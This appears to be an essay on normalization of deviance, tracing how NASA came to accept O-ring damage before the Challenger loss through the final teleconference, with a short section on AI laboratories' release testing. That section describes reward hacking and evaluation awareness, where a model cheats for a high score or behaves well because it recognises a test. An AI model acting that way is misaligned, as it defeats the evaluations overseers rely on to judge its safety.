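# Normalization of deviance among safety-minded engineers, from the space shuttle to AI laboratories

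## What normalization of deviance is

Normalization of deviance happens when a group redefines evidence that departs from its own standard as acceptable, so the standard drops without anyone deciding to lower it. The American sociologist Diane Vaughan introduced the idea in *The Challenger Launch Decision*, her 1996 book about the loss of the space shuttle Challenger. The shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff on 28 January 1986, and all seven people aboard died.

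The case is puzzling because NASA, the US space agency, had known about the fault for years and kept flying the shuttle. Rubber seals called O-rings kept hot gas from escaping through the joints of the shuttle's booster rockets, and the designers expected the gas never to touch them. Inspectors found a partly burned ring after the second shuttle flight, in November 1981, and more after later flights. Some competent NASA engineers had feared this kind of accident even earlier. The Presidential Commission that investigated the accident found a memo from January 1978, three years before the first flight, in which a NASA branch chief warned of "hot gas leaks and resulting catastrophic failure".

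### The joint, the reviews and the waivers

Each shuttle launched with two solid rocket boosters, which the contractor Morton Thiokol built under the supervision of NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center in Alabama. Each booster's steel case was a stack of segments. Two O-rings ran around each joint between segments, with putty in front to protect them from heat. The primary ring had to seal the joint at ignition, and the secondary ring was a backup.

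NASA ranked parts by what would happen if they failed. "Criticality 1" meant that a failure could destroy the vehicle or kill the crew and that the part had no backup. "1R" meant that a failure could have the same consequence, but the part had a backup. The joint was first classified as 1R. Marshall changed it to 1 in December 1982, after its managers accepted test evidence that the joint could flex open under pressure and leave the second ring useless. The joint then no longer met NASA's requirement that most shuttle systems be able to survive at least one failure and still end the mission safely. In March 1983 NASA headquarters approved a waiver, which is documented permission to proceed without meeting a requirement.

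NASA held a Flight Readiness Review, a series of meetings in four tiers, before every shuttle launch. According to the Presidential Commission, contractors at Level IV certified their hardware in writing to NASA's project managers at Level III, who certified it to the shuttle program manager at Level II. The associate administrator for space flight chaired the Level I review about two weeks before launch. Managers also placed a "launch constraint" on problems serious enough to justify stopping a flight.

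### The Commission's account and Vaughan's

President Reagan gave the Commission, led by former attorney general William Rogers, three months to investigate. It concluded that NASA and Thiokol had accepted escalating risk "apparently because they 'got away with it last time'". One member, the physicist Richard Feynman, compared the launches to Russian roulette. The Commission found that Marshall's booster manager had waived a launch constraint on the O-rings for six flights in a row without officials at Levels I and II knowing, and that Thiokol's management had overruled its own engineers the night before the launch to accommodate "a major customer". According to *Power to Explore*, a history of the Marshall center, the Commission held that managers had known, or should have known, that the joints were hazardous.

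The press mostly reported that managers had known of the risk, which is very different from saying they should have known. *Theorizing disaster* (Vaughan, 2004) describes the account that became accepted, in which managers under extraordinary schedule pressure knowingly took a chance and broke internal rules to launch on time.

Vaughan at first believed that NASA had broken its own rules. She was looking for a case of misconduct by an organization that was not run for profit, and she defined misconduct as requiring broken rules. She closely studied the three most controversial violations that the Commission had identified. In the 13th month, she found that the actions she had taken for violations complied with NASA's rules. "My hypothesis went into the trash can," she writes, "and I started over."

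Much of the misunderstanding came from NASA's vocabulary. Commissioners at the hearings were angry that a manager would "waive" a launch constraint, because they took the word to mean "ignore". Vaughan found that at NASA a constraint called for an extra review before flight, and a waiver was a signed record that engineers had completed the review and justified an exception. Feynman was shocked to see "acceptable risk" on the booster charts, but the Commission had pulled charts only for the boosters, and Vaughan found the same phrase on charts for other shuttle parts. She then found a 1981 NASA document, written before the first flight, stating that some risk would remain in an experimental vehicle after every precaution and that engineers had to judge before each launch whether to accept it. The phrase meant that someone had done the required analysis. Even "catastrophe", which the Thiokol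 engineer Roger Boisjoly used in a 1985 warning memo, was an official category of failure, and over 700 shuttle parts were in the same category as the boosters.

One of her examples is weaker than these. She faults the Commission for reporting that Leon Ray, a NASA engineer, called the joint design "unacceptable" in 1977, when he had said it was unacceptable to leave the design unchanged. But the Commission gives Ray's wording correctly in its chapter on the joint's history. It also cites a 1979 memo, drafted by Ray, that called Thiokol's view of the joint "completely unacceptable", so some of the early objections were as strong as they sound.

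Her evidence was mostly written before the accident. It included over 122,000 pages of NASA documents in the National Archives and about 9,000 pages of transcripts from 160 interviews by government investigators. (In a 1998 article she gives a different count, more than 200,000 documents from NASA and its contractors.) Nearly 60 percent of the people investigators interviewed never testified before the Commission. She also used the Freedom of Information Act to get the engineering risk assessments for every launch, and worked through the decisions in the order people had made them. She put off interviewing the five key NASA managers until 1992. *Risk in the rules* (Davies, 1996) says she did so because hindsight would distort what people remembered after so public a disaster.

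Vaughan thinks the Commission went wrong for ordinary reasons. Its members were short of time, relied on staff who condensed the interviews, and searched the archive by name and keyword, which took memos out of sequence. Her own method is also limited, because files of this kind are good evidence that people followed a procedure but much poorer evidence of what they privately suspected.

The two accounts overlap. The Commission also wrote that management "came to accept erosion and blow-by as unavoidable and an acceptable flight risk" (blow-by is gas leaking past a ring), which is nearly a description of normalization. The accounts disagree about whether the people involved knew they were gambling and whether they broke rules to do it. Scholars still dispute whether "mistake" is the right word for what happened.

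### The definition

Vaughan, in *Rational Choice, Situated Action, and the Social Control of Organizations* (1998), describes the core of normalization of deviance as an understanding that engineers and managers reached together, which let them continue working "as if nothing were wrong" even though they kept seeing evidence to the contrary.

The process ran in a cycle. A booster came back with an anomaly, meaning damage or behavior that the design had not predicted. Engineers first treated it as a sign of danger. They tested, calculated, identified a cause and often a fix, and concluded that the joint could tolerate that much damage. The shuttle flew again and returned. The damage they had just accepted then became the baseline for judging the next anomaly. Engineers had an argument and some data for every step, and NASA came to accept more damage to the seals without anyone having to propose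 that it should.

"Deviance" has two meanings in the phrase "normalization of deviance." The O-rings deviated from what their designers had predicted, and everyone at NASA who worked on them could see that. NASA's conduct also deviated from what outsiders think proper for an agency flying people on damaged hardware, but insiders did not see their conduct as deviant until after the accident.

Vaughan gives three causes and holds that none would have been enough alone. The first, which she calls the production of culture, is the cycle itself, in which the people working on the boosters built up a shared belief that the joint was safe. The second is production pressure, the influence of schedule, budget and competition on technical judgment. She keeps this part of the Commission's account but broadens it. She argues that engineers felt the pressure as well as managers, since their profession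 had taught both to regard compromise between cost, schedule and safety as normal work. The third is structural secrecy, in which division of labor, hierarchy and specialization keep people from seeing the whole of a problem even when no one is hiding it. In the Flight Readiness Review, day-long arguments and thick packages of charts at the bottom tier shrank to two pages and ten minutes by the top tier, and senior officials could question only what reached them.

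### Neighboring explanations

Vaughan set out to confirm, and then gave up, an explanation known in the study of corporate crime as the amoral calculator, a manager who weighs the likely penalty against the gain and breaks the law when the gain is larger. The standard illustration is the Ford Pinto. Ford officials weighed the cost of redesigning a dangerous car against the expected deaths, valued at $200,000 each, and kept building it. The remedy depends on which explanation is right, because punishment can deter a calculator but is unlikely to deter people who see no violation in what they are doing and expect good to come of it. Even the Pinto may not be a clear case. Frank Cullen, who wrote the main study of it, told Vaughan that the executives may have thought they were following the norms of their industry.

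Groupthink is the psychologist Irving Janis's term for members of a close-knit group suppressing their doubts to preserve agreement. It may describe parts of a single meeting, but it fits the longer history poorly. NASA staffed its reviews with outsiders whose job was to attack the booster group's analysis, and the same decisions recurred for years while the people making them changed.

Complacency is harder to distinguish from normalization of deviance. People were plainly paying attention: the files record many tests and repairs, and Vaughan reproduces a 1985 photograph of two technicians in surgical scrubs fitting an O-ring into its groove. Yet L. Michael Weeks, who approved the 1983 waiver at headquarters, told the Commission that the booster had seemed "probably one of the least worrisome things we had in the program". This was a kind of complacency, but on Vaughan's account the analysis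 and reviews had produced it. If she is right, urging people to be more careful would have changed little, because they felt safe as a result of their careful work.

Popular writers most often confuse normalization of deviance with routine rule-breaking. Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, published for the disaster's fortieth anniversary, explains the concept as deviation from norms, "in this instance, safety protocols". Psych Safety's *Normalisation of Deviance (Challenger)* says the idea is not about rule-breaking as such, but illustrates it with skipped checklists and silenced alarms. Clinical writers also often mean a nurse or surgeon who skips a step because skipping it did no harm last time. Flight Safety Australia's *Safety in mind* (2017) stays closer to Vaughan's book and quotes her summary: "no intentional managerial wrongdoing, no rule violations,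 no conspiracy".

In both rule-breaking and what Vaughan found at NASA, a run of good outcomes makes a departure feel ordinary, and Vaughan thinks normalization helps to explain real violations in other organizations. But people at NASA were conforming to the rules, which changes what could have caught the problem. An inspector with a rulebook can find a skipped checklist, but at NASA would have found signed waivers and completed reviews.

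Other theorists have looked for the causes of disaster in the ordinary work that precedes it. In 1978, Barry Turner described an "incubation period" in which warning signs accumulate while people overlook or misread them. Normalization is one way this can happen. Charles Perrow put more weight on the technology in *Normal Accidents* (1984), arguing that some accidents are inevitable in complex, tightly coupled systems. Sidney Dekker later applied the idea of small, locally sensible steps toward disaster to complex organizations in general, calling it "drift into failure."

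### AI laboratories, and what "safety-minded" means

A frontier laboratory, a company such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind that trains the most capable AI models, has its own launch routine. Before releasing a model, its staff, sometimes with outside testers, check whether the model could give serious help with threats such as a cyberattack or a biological weapon, and compare the results with thresholds in the company's written safety policy. They also look for bad behavior by the model. One common kind is reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score by cheating instead of doing the task. A model may also recognize that it is being tested, which makes its good behavior in the test weaker evidence of how it will behave elsewhere. This problem, called evaluation awareness, has no close parallel in rocketry. The company decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable and publishes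 a system card, which describes the tests, the bad behavior testers observed, and the reasons for considering release acceptable.

Engineers are sincerely safety-minded, at NASA or at an AI laboratory, if they want to prevent accidents and will give something up to do so. They can have this motive and still misjudge the danger, and their tests may be unable to reveal the mistake. Sacrifices are better evidence of the motive than statements, and the shuttle program made several. NASA had postponed Challenger's last launch three times and the Columbia launch just before it seven times. The booster engineers who argued against launching Challenger had earlier held up another flight for two months. They had also prepared the charts and risk assessments that NASA relied on when it accepted the damaged seals year after year.

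## How O-ring damage became an acceptable risk

Vaughan put the booster decisions of 1977 to 1985 in chronological order and found the same five steps repeating. Engineers saw a signal of danger, and someone acknowledged it officially, for example by opening a problem report. Engineers then reviewed the evidence, the organization officially accepted the risk, and the shuttle launched.

The tenth shuttle flight, STS 41-B, began one of the clearest rounds of damage, analysis and acceptance. It launched on 3 February 1984 and returned with a burn 0.040 inches deep in one of its primary O-rings. Thiokol filed a problem report and Marshall opened a tracking record. Thiokol then calculated that a jet of hot gas could remove at most 0.090 inches of a ring, and pointed to a laboratory test in which a ring with 0.095 inches missing still sealed at three times the motor's pressure. On 8 March, Marshall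 staff wrote in the tracking record that the damage was "not a constraint to future launches". Later that month, headquarters agreed to fly, accepting that gas might reach the rings again. The next shuttle launched on 6 April and returned with another eroded ring.

According to *Flight Readiness Review Treatment of O-ring Problems*, an appendix to the Rogers Commission's report, a review on 8 March was the first at which anyone called O-ring erosion "acceptable".

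### Why each round started from the last one

The designers had expected no erosion, so the original standard was zero, and every damaged ring failed it. Once NASA had decided to fly anyway, reviewers could not use that standard to judge whether the damage was getting worse. Thiokol's calculation gave them a number they could use instead. Vaughan writes that the first decision to accept the risk set a quantitative engineering standard, and that a successful mission then made it a precedent.

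The Flight Readiness Reviews reinforced this by concentrating on what had changed. In its manuals, NASA told reviewers to establish how each flight differed "from previous missions". Lawrence Mulloy, Marshall's booster project manager, told the Presidential Commission that when a problem was still open, he checked whether recent flights had produced anything that undermined the earlier reasoning, and whether the damage was "within our experience base". An engineer could honestly answer that it was. The Commission found that NASA kept tracking only anomalies outside its earlier experience, so a serious problem could drop out of the tracking system if it happened often enough.

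Engineers also couldn't learn what had happened to the rings during a flight until the vehicle returned, as Vaughan told Columbia Magazine. Each launch therefore also tested the previous decision, and people took a safe return as support for it. How much a run of successes can prove is a separate question.

According to Vaughan, the people who worked on the joint at Marshall and Thiokol developed a work-group culture, the shared belief that it was safe to fly, by going through the five steps together. They wrote the charts, defended them against hostile questions, signed them, and went back to them when the next damaged ring arrived. Newcomers did not have to be taught the belief, because they inherited a file of completed analyses that all reached the same conclusion.

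Marshall and Thiokol argued for eight years over how far the joint opened under pressure, but they agreed that the shuttle could fly while the dispute continued. In August 1985 they planned a "referee" test to settle the matter, and they had not finished it when Challenger launched.

### The record from 1977 to 1985

Field joints, assembled at the launch site, connected the segments of the booster case, and one of them failed on Challenger. A nozzle joint connected the nozzle to the bottom of the case. The table shows five rounds.

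| Event | What engineers expected | What they found | Why they accepted it | New limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case pressure test, 1977 | Pressure would close the joint | The joint opened by up to 0.052 inches | Thiokol doubted that it mattered; NASA later relied on thicker shims and larger O-rings | The joint could open as long as the primary ring sealed |
| STS-2, November 1981 | No hot gas on the rings | 0.053 inches of erosion in a field joint | Thiokol blamed holes in the putty and tested a new one | None |
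| STS 41-B, February 1984 | No erosion | 0.040 inches in a field joint and 0.039 in a nozzle joint | A ring with 0.095 inches missing had sealed in a test | 0.090 inches of erosion |
| STS 51-C, January 1985 | Limited erosion of rings that had sealed | Gas past the primary rings of two field joints, and heat on one secondary ring | Exposure was brief, a second ring was present, and such cold was unlikely to return | Some gas past a primary ring |
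| STS 51-B, April 1985 | At most 0.090 inches of erosion | A primary nozzle ring that never sealed and lost 0.171 inches; 0.032 inches lost from the secondary | A weak leak check had missed a faulty seal | Some erosion of a secondary nozzle ring, if the joint passed a stronger leak check |

Engineers ran the 1977 test to check the strength of the steel. They filled a case with water at about one and a half times the pressure of a burning motor, and the case held. But instruments at the joint showed the two metal parts bending away from each other. This effect, called joint rotation, loosened the rings when they should have tightened. Thiokol scheduled no further tests of it, but Marshall's engineers took it more seriously. In February 1979 Leon Ray took the data to two O-ring manufacturers. Staff at one said the gap was larger than any they had experience with and suggested a different type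 of seal.

In 1980 a NASA certification committee asked for full-scale motor firings with propellant at 40 to 90°F and a burst test with one O-ring removed. The program replied that its existing and planned tests were enough, given the thicker shims and larger rings. The committee judged the motor's certification satisfactory that September. NASA had accepted the first departure from the design before any shuttle flew.

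Sources disagree about how NASA classified the joint after that. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board (2003), which investigated the loss of the second shuttle, wrote that NASA raised the joint to Criticality 1 and later demoted it to 1R, the category for parts with a backup. Documents in the Presidential Commission's report show the opposite order. NASA listed the joint as 1R on 24 November 1980, and Marshall changed it to 1 on 17 December 1982. The Commission treats it as Criticality 1 from then until the accident.

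The confusion probably comes from NASA's and Thiokol's paperwork. The 1980 entry listed the second ring as a backup but warned that no one could verify that it would work once the motor reached about 40 percent of its maximum pressure. After the change to Criticality 1, some Marshall and Thiokol documents still listed the joint as 1R, and managers went on thinking of it that way. Glynn Lunney, who helped approve the 1983 waiver as shuttle program manager, testified that he had expected the second ring to work except when a joint's parts were all at the unfavorable end of their permitted sizes.

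STS-2 fits Vaughan's sequence badly. No one discussed its damaged ring in the reviews for the next flight, and Marshall gave the problem no tracking number. Thiokol did study the putty, but there was no official acknowledgment or acceptance of the risk. Mulloy testified that no one anticipated erosion when he took over the booster project a year after the flight. The reviews also left out heat damage to both nozzle joints on the sixth flight, in April 1983. Vaughan's five steps describe the years from 1984 onward much better than the years before.

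The 0.053 inches of erosion on STS-2 remained the deepest that inspectors found in a field joint before the accident, which also complicates the usual picture of engineers accepting deeper and deeper burns. Later field joints lost 0.040 inches, then 0.028, then 0.038. A reviewer who looked only at depth would have seen no upward trend in the kind of joint that destroyed Challenger. Damage did become more frequent, and NASA became willing to fly with more kinds of it. Depth increased sharply only in the nozzle joints.

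#### The leak check

The damage became more frequent partly because of a safety measure. After assembling a joint, technicians pumped air between the two rings to check that they sealed. At low pressure the putty could hold the air even if a ring was bad, hiding the fault, so NASA raised the test pressure on the field joints in stages, from 50 pounds per square inch (psi) to 200. The stronger test blew holes in the putty. During launch, hot gas came through the holes in narrow jets and burned the rings.

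The first nine flights had produced one field-joint anomaly. After NASA raised the field-joint test pressure to 200 psi, more than half of the flights had an anomaly in those joints. The share of flights with damaged nozzle joints rose from 12 percent to 56 percent when NASA raised the nozzle test pressure from 50 to 100 psi, and to 88 percent after it raised the pressure to 200 psi.

Mulloy and Thiokol's Brian Russell told the Commission that they had known about this effect. Their choice was defensible, since a ring that passes a proper test and is then scorched may be safer than one that was never properly tested. But it also let the engineers explain the increasing erosion as a known side effect of the leak check, when it might also have been a reason to doubt the joint.

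#### The cold launch

STS 51-C launched on 24 January 1985 with its O-rings at 53°F, colder than on any previous flight. Hot gas got past the primary ring in two field joints before the ring sealed. Roger Boisjoly of Thiokol testified that the grease between the rings had turned black "just like coal".

This damage was different in kind from the damage NASA had accepted in 1984. The 0.090-inch limit was based on a jet of gas burning the surface of a ring that had already sealed. Gas flowing past an unsealed ring removes rubber much faster. Boisjoly described a race between the ring sealing and the ring burning away.

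Mulloy responded with an urgent message asking for a history of every case of erosion, and Thiokol prepared its most detailed analysis yet. It reported that low temperature had made the leak more likely and that the next flight might behave the same way, and concluded that the condition was "not desirable but is acceptable". Mulloy took an 18-page version to a Marshall review on 12 February. The version presented at Level I nine days later was one page long and did not mention temperature. It justified the risk by "limited exposure and redundancy" and cited the review of March 1984. But that review had considered jets striking a ring, and Marshall had declared the joint non-redundant more than two years before the Level I presentation.

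Thiokol then tested how quickly the rubber sprang back when the metal around it moved. At 100°F the ring stayed in contact with the metal. At 75°F it lost contact for 2.4 seconds, and at 50°F it had not regained contact after ten minutes, when the engineers stopped the test. Thiokol reported the result internally in June and sent it to Marshall in August. When Thiokol briefed Marshall on the joint in September, it left out temperature.

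#### The failed nozzle seal and the launch constraint

STS 51-B flew on 29 April 1985, but Thiokol did not take apart the left nozzle joint until 25 June, eight days after another shuttle had launched. The primary O-ring had never sealed. It had eroded by 0.171 inches, almost twice the supposed maximum. The secondary O-ring had stopped the gas, but it had burned too.

Engineers concluded that the 100 psi leak check had missed a faulty ring, and NASA raised the nozzle test to 200 psi. On 2 July Mulloy presented the problem to Level I as closed. Sally Ride, an astronaut on the Commission, later asked him why this failure had not cast doubt on the analysis of the field joints too. He answered that the field joints already had the stronger leak check, and that it ensured their primary rings could seal.

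Mulloy had test data for this explanation, and it may well account for the nozzle failure. But he kept the 0.090-inch limit by applying it only to rings that sealed, and Thiokol's tests had just shown that a cold ring might not follow the metal quickly enough to seal.

In July Mulloy placed a launch constraint on the nozzle problem, then waived it flight by flight. A 1980 Marshall letter required that, before a constraint was lifted, engineers either fix the problem or have enough reason, such as a changed configuration, to conclude that it "will not occur" on the next flight. Mulloy could argue that the new leak check was such a change, but in his testimony he described a weaker condition, that the damage should stay within what NASA had tested and seen before.

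The constraint also fits poorly with Vaughan's claim that people followed the rules. According to the Commission, not telling Level II about it violated NASA's problem-reporting requirements. The Commission also found no mention of the constraint or its waivers in any Flight Readiness Review briefing. Level I had heard about the burned rings on 2 July, so the damage was hardly covered up, but senior officials did not learn that Marshall had formally classed it as a reason not to launch.

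The wording of the reviews kept changing. Erosion was "acceptable" in March 1984 and "allowable" by September. In September 1985 Marshall reported 0.064 inches of nozzle erosion as "within experience base", and in November 0.075 inches as within "previously accepted experience". Both nozzle joints eroded on the flight launched later that month, but on 11 December Level I heard that the flight had produced no anomalies. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board compares the experience base to an elastic waistband that stretched to hold each larger departure from the design.

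The O-ring problem was closed in the tracking record in a similar way. Marshall asked Thiokol in December to close problems that had been open for more than six months, and Russell drafted a request to close the O-ring items while his task force was still looking for a fix. Asked why, he told the Commission, "Because I was asked to do it." Mulloy testified that he had rejected the request, but staff marked the problem closed on 23 January 1986 anyway. As a result, the constraint did not come up in the review for Challenger's last flight.

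### The safety factor

NASA defended its decisions by citing a safety margin. Mulloy told the Commission that a ring could lose 0.125 inches and still seal, while the deepest erosion in a field joint had been 0.053 inches, "a factor of two and a half". Alton Keel, the Commission's executive director, replied that the flight reviews had relied on a much smaller margin, about 5 percent, between a predicted worst case of 0.090 inches and a test at 0.095, and Mulloy agreed. For Challenger's last flight, officials claimed a safety factor of three because the erosion on STS 51-C had been only a third as deep as the cut that made a ring fail in an experiment.

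These figures are all arithmetically correct. They differ because officials compared the test result sometimes with the worst damage they had seen and sometimes with the worst they had predicted. The first comparison looks much better, but it is little help in judging the next flight unless something prevents the damage from getting worse.

In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, Feynman objected to calling the rubber that remained a safety factor. Suppose engineers build a bridge to carry three times its expected load, to allow for unexpected loads and flaws in the material. If the expected load cracks a beam a third of the way through, the design has failed, and the bridge does not have a safety factor of three even though it is still standing. The O-rings were not supposed to erode, so erosion was evidence that something was wrong with the joint, and the remaining rubber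 did not show that the joint was safe.

Feynman's argument does not rule out flying with damaged parts. He mentions that the US Federal Aviation Administration was considering rules that would allow for the time a crack in a turbine blade takes to grow, but only with thoroughly tested materials, known models and operation within a known range. Partial damage can be evidence of a safety margin when engineers understand what limits the damage. The dispute is about whether NASA understood the erosion, and Feynman had the better evidence on that question.

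In the model used for the predictions, erosion rose as the heat of the gas jet to the power of 0.58. Engineers had chosen that exponent because it best fit data on a similar material. Some of the measurements were twice the value on the fitted curve and others were half, so Feynman thought that erosion twice as deep as predicted was plausible from this error alone. No one could predict the strength of the jet, because it depended on holes in the putty. A ring could also fail without eroding all the way through, because gas could get past it.

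Feynman found the same drift in the shuttle's main engines, which other people built and managed. NASA originally allowed an engine to run for only half as long as two test engines had run without failure. Then cracks appeared in turbine blades, the earliest after the equivalent of 1,375 seconds at full power, and NASA made that the limit. It could still claim that no engine had failed because it counted only a completely broken blade as a failure. Feynman acknowledged that cracks might grow slowly enough for this to be safe, and three engines had run for a long time with cracked blades that did not break.

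The phrase "acceptable risk" appeared on charts for many shuttle parts, and Vaughan took this as evidence that the booster group was following normal procedure. The engine history supports her on that point, but it also suggests that the normal procedure was part of the problem and that a work group's private culture cannot fully explain why O-ring damage was accepted.

### Why the decisions looked sound

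NASA treated the shuttle as an operational vehicle, but it was still experimental. In *System Effects*, a later essay, Vaughan notes that many parts behaved unexpectedly on every mission, so a burned O-ring was one of many problems that needed attention. One Marshall manager told her that he had spent far more time on the boosters' parachutes than on the O-rings, because a failed parachute sank an expensive booster while an eroded ring cost almost nothing.

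The evidence also came in an order that made it easy to misread. After STS-2, seven flights passed before another field joint showed a problem. After damage on STS 41-D in August 1984, the next two flights had no damage. Vaughan calls these signals mixed because engineers would see damage, make a change, and then see flights that seemed to confirm the change had worked. She calls other signals weak because their cause seemed unlikely to recur, as with the record cold before STS 51-C. By late 1985, damage had become routine. Reviewers usually saw these cases one at a time, and the nozzle damage from two flights in 1985 does not appear in any Flight Readiness Review.

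But judging problems one at a time is only part of the explanation, because in 1985 people did review the cases together. Thiokol compiled the history for Mulloy in February. On 19 August, Thiokol and Marshall briefed headquarters on all the known erosion. They called the lack of a good secondary seal in the field joint "most critical" but still recommended flying. The Commission thought the briefing was detailed enough to require a fix before the next flight, which launched eight days later. The people at the briefing had the whole record, but they interpreted it based on conclusions they had already reached.

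They also had repairs under way, which made the risk look temporary. Thiokol had changed the putty and set up a task force, which by the end of August 1985 had listed 43 possible designs for the field joint and 20 for the nozzle joint. In April 1984, NASA's deputy administrator had ordered a formal review of the seals by the end of May, but it took until the August 1985 briefing. Marshall had recorded the order as separate from flight readiness, so no launch had to wait for the review, and the shuttle flew nine times in the meantime.

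The Columbia Accident Investigation Board uses this history to reject Feynman's comparison with Russian roulette, because a person playing roulette knows that the next shot may kill, and most people at NASA did not think that about the next launch. This is a fair account of their state of mind, but it is not independent support for Vaughan. She helped develop the Board's chapters on organizational causes, according to *NASA Challenger Launch Decision*, a summary of the case by the aviation consultancy Aerossurance. Feynman's comparison also does not depend on what managers believed, since his point was that surviving one shot is no evidence about the next.

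Not everyone continued to believe the risk was acceptable. Vaughan writes that Boisjoly and Ray considered the boosters an acceptable risk until the night before the launch. Yet on 31 July 1985, after seeing the failed nozzle seal, Boisjoly wrote to Thiokol's vice president of engineering that the company had "mistakenly accepted" flying without fear of failure while it looked for a solution. He wrote that if a field joint failed in the same way, it would be a "jump ball" whether the joint held. In October his colleague Robert Ebeling opened a report on the task force with "HELP!" and complained that only eight to ten engineers were really committed to it. By December Ebeling was telling other members that Thiokol should ship no more motors until it had fixed the joint. When a commissioner asked whether he had voiced this concern, he answered, "Unfortunately, not to the right people."

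## Why the engineers' objections failed on the eve of the Challenger launch

Ebeling eventually reached the right people. On the afternoon of 27 January 1986, he warned about the cold forecast for Challenger's launch the next morning, and by that evening 34 engineers and managers at three sites were discussing it by telephone. Thiokol recommended against launching but withdrew the recommendation a little over two hours into the call.

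Vaughan thinks this decision had the same causes as the earlier ones. In her account, people kept believing the joint was an acceptable risk because they had come to see schedule and cost as part of good engineering, which she calls the culture of production, and because structural secrecy kept most of them from seeing how weak the evidence was.

### The culture of production

Vaughan bases this idea on research about the engineering profession. Corporations and government projects fund much of engineers' education, which prepares them to work with limited money, follow rules, leave final decisions to managers, and accept an adequate solution when the best one costs too much. Their specialized skills also make it hard to change employers, so they tend to adopt their employer's goals.

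Financial pressure strengthened these habits. The White House and Congress cut NASA's budget at the start of the shuttle program and made efficiency the measure of success, and NASA's leaders sped up the launch schedule to protect their funding. Engineers thought about the schedule without being ordered to. One told investigators that its importance was obvious from seeing people "working evenings and weekends round the clock". A booster manager told Vaughan that the procedures required for each flight were multiplying so fast that the system was about to collapse under them.

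The booster project's chief engineer told her that engineers had not thought the joint was the best design, but a redesign would take money and time, so anyone who wanted one had to show "a technical issue that is unsafe to fly". People who doubted the joint therefore already carried the burden of proof years before the teleconference, at least when they asked for a new design.

Normalization of deviance is hard to test, because almost any compromise between safety and schedule fits it. People at NASA could delay a launch without challenging the culture if they had a reason that everyone recognized, so the agency's frequent delays don't necessarily count against the idea. Managers called off Challenger's launch on 27 January because of crosswinds, for example. But NASA had no launch limit for the temperature of the booster joints, so an engineer worried about cold O-rings had to persuade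 people that there should be one.

### Structural secrecy

Information about the joint shrank over time as well as on its way up through the Flight Readiness Reviews. Arnold Aldrich, the shuttle program manager at Level II, went back through the reports his office had received. In early 1984 the booster project had given figures for the erosion. About a year later it referred to those figures, and after that it reported only that erosion had happened again and was not a concern. The readiness papers for Challenger's last flight were several inches thick and did not mention the O-rings.

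A rule change had also cut Level II off from the daily record of problems. According to the Presidential Commission, until 1983 project managers had to report problems with flight-critical hardware, and any trends in them, to Level II. NASA then dropped most of this requirement to streamline the program for routine operations. The director of safety at the Johnson Space Center in Houston, where Level II had its office, submitted the change. In 1984 and 1985 Marshall sent its monthly problem reports to many people, but only one of them was at Johnson, an engineer in the flight control division.

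The safety staff were poorly placed to notice what was missing. NASA's chief engineer was responsible for safety, reliability and quality across the agency and had a staff of 20. One of them spent a quarter of his time on the shuttle's reliability and quality, and another spent a tenth. At Marshall, the head of reliability and quality reported to the director of science and engineering, who oversaw development of the hardware that the safety staff were supposed to check.

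Nobody at Marshall analyzed the trend in O-ring damage, although this was a standard task for a reliability office. Wiley Bunn, who ran Marshall's reliability office, told the Commission that his staff had the figures and that, when properly assembled, "the data just jumps off the page at you". Nobody thought to invite a safety representative to the teleconference.

People throughout the program knew that O-rings were burning, but not how uncertain the reasons for accepting the damage were. Outside safety panels heard about a problem only if NASA's engineers had already classed it as serious. This structural secrecy explains the years before the accident well. It explains the last night less well, because several managers had the information by then and could have passed it on by telephone.

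### The teleconference

Crosswinds stopped the launch planned for 27 January. At about 1 p.m. Eastern time that day, the manager of Marshall's rocket motor office raised the first question about the cold by asking a Thiokol colleague whether the company had any concerns about the temperature. An hour later NASA's Mission Management Team, which was responsible for the shuttle in the last two days before launch, heard that temperatures would stay in the low twenties Fahrenheit for about 11 hours. Its members discussed drains and fire-suppression water but not the O-rings. The team asked everyone to call if a problem came up.

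Ebeling gathered Thiokol's engineers in Utah at about 2:30. He recalled that they agreed "we were way below our data base". He phoned Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative at the Kennedy Space Center in Florida, who obtained a forecast of 26°F for the planned launch time. McDonald asked that Robert Lund, the vice president of engineering, take part, and said that engineers, not program managers, should make the decision.

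In a first call at 5:45 p.m., Thiokol suggested delaying the launch until at least noon the next day. Judson Lovingood, deputy manager of Marshall's shuttle office, understood this as a recommendation to delay and proposed telling Aldrich, but his superior, Stanley Reinartz, thought Thiokol was only raising questions. Reinartz later told the Commission that he himself had decided not to take the matter to Level II.

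#### The recommendation and Marshall's response

The main call began at 8:45 p.m., after Thiokol had faxed its charts, some of them handwritten, to Marshall and Kennedy. Boisjoly argued that cold could make a ring seal too late. Tests suggested that a ring could keep contact with the metal for the first 170 milliseconds after ignition, but was less likely to seal between 170 and 330 milliseconds. Cold would harden the ring and thicken the grease around it, so the ring would move more slowly. Boisjoly compared this to pushing a brick, rather than a sponge, into a crack. If the primary ring sealed too late, the joint might already have opened too far for the secondary ring to work.

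Lund then recommended not launching until the O-rings reached 53°F, their temperature on STS 51-C, the coldest earlier flight. Thiokol had never before recommended against a launch, according to Aerossurance. Mulloy asked Joe Kilminster, Thiokol's vice president for boosters, what he thought, and Kilminster said he could not recommend launching against his engineers' advice.

George Hardy, Marshall's deputy director of science and engineering, said he was "appalled" by the recommendation. He later testified that he had said "somewhat appalled" and meant Thiokol's interpretation of some of the data. Mulloy objected that Thiokol was inventing a new launch rule the night before a launch, after 24 flights without such a rule. At some point he asked, "My God, Thiokol, when do you want me to launch, next April?" He told the Commission that he might have used some of those words but doubted anyone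 outside Kennedy had heard them.

Hardy also said he would not launch over Thiokol's objection, so the company could have stopped the launch by repeating its advice. Instead, Kilminster asked for five minutes to talk privately.

#### The caucus and the reversal

The Utah group muted the line for about half an hour. Jerald Mason, the senior Thiokol executive in the room, said they had to make a management decision. He pointed to tests in which a ring had sealed with 0.125 inches cut out of it. Boisjoly and another engineer, Arnold Thompson, kept arguing against the launch. Thompson walked up the table to the managers and sketched the joint, then stopped when he saw he was not persuading them. Boisjoly showed them photographs of the soot from STS 51-C and gave up for the same reason.

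Mason then told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Mason, Lund, Kilminster and one other vice president made the decision without asking the engineers to vote.

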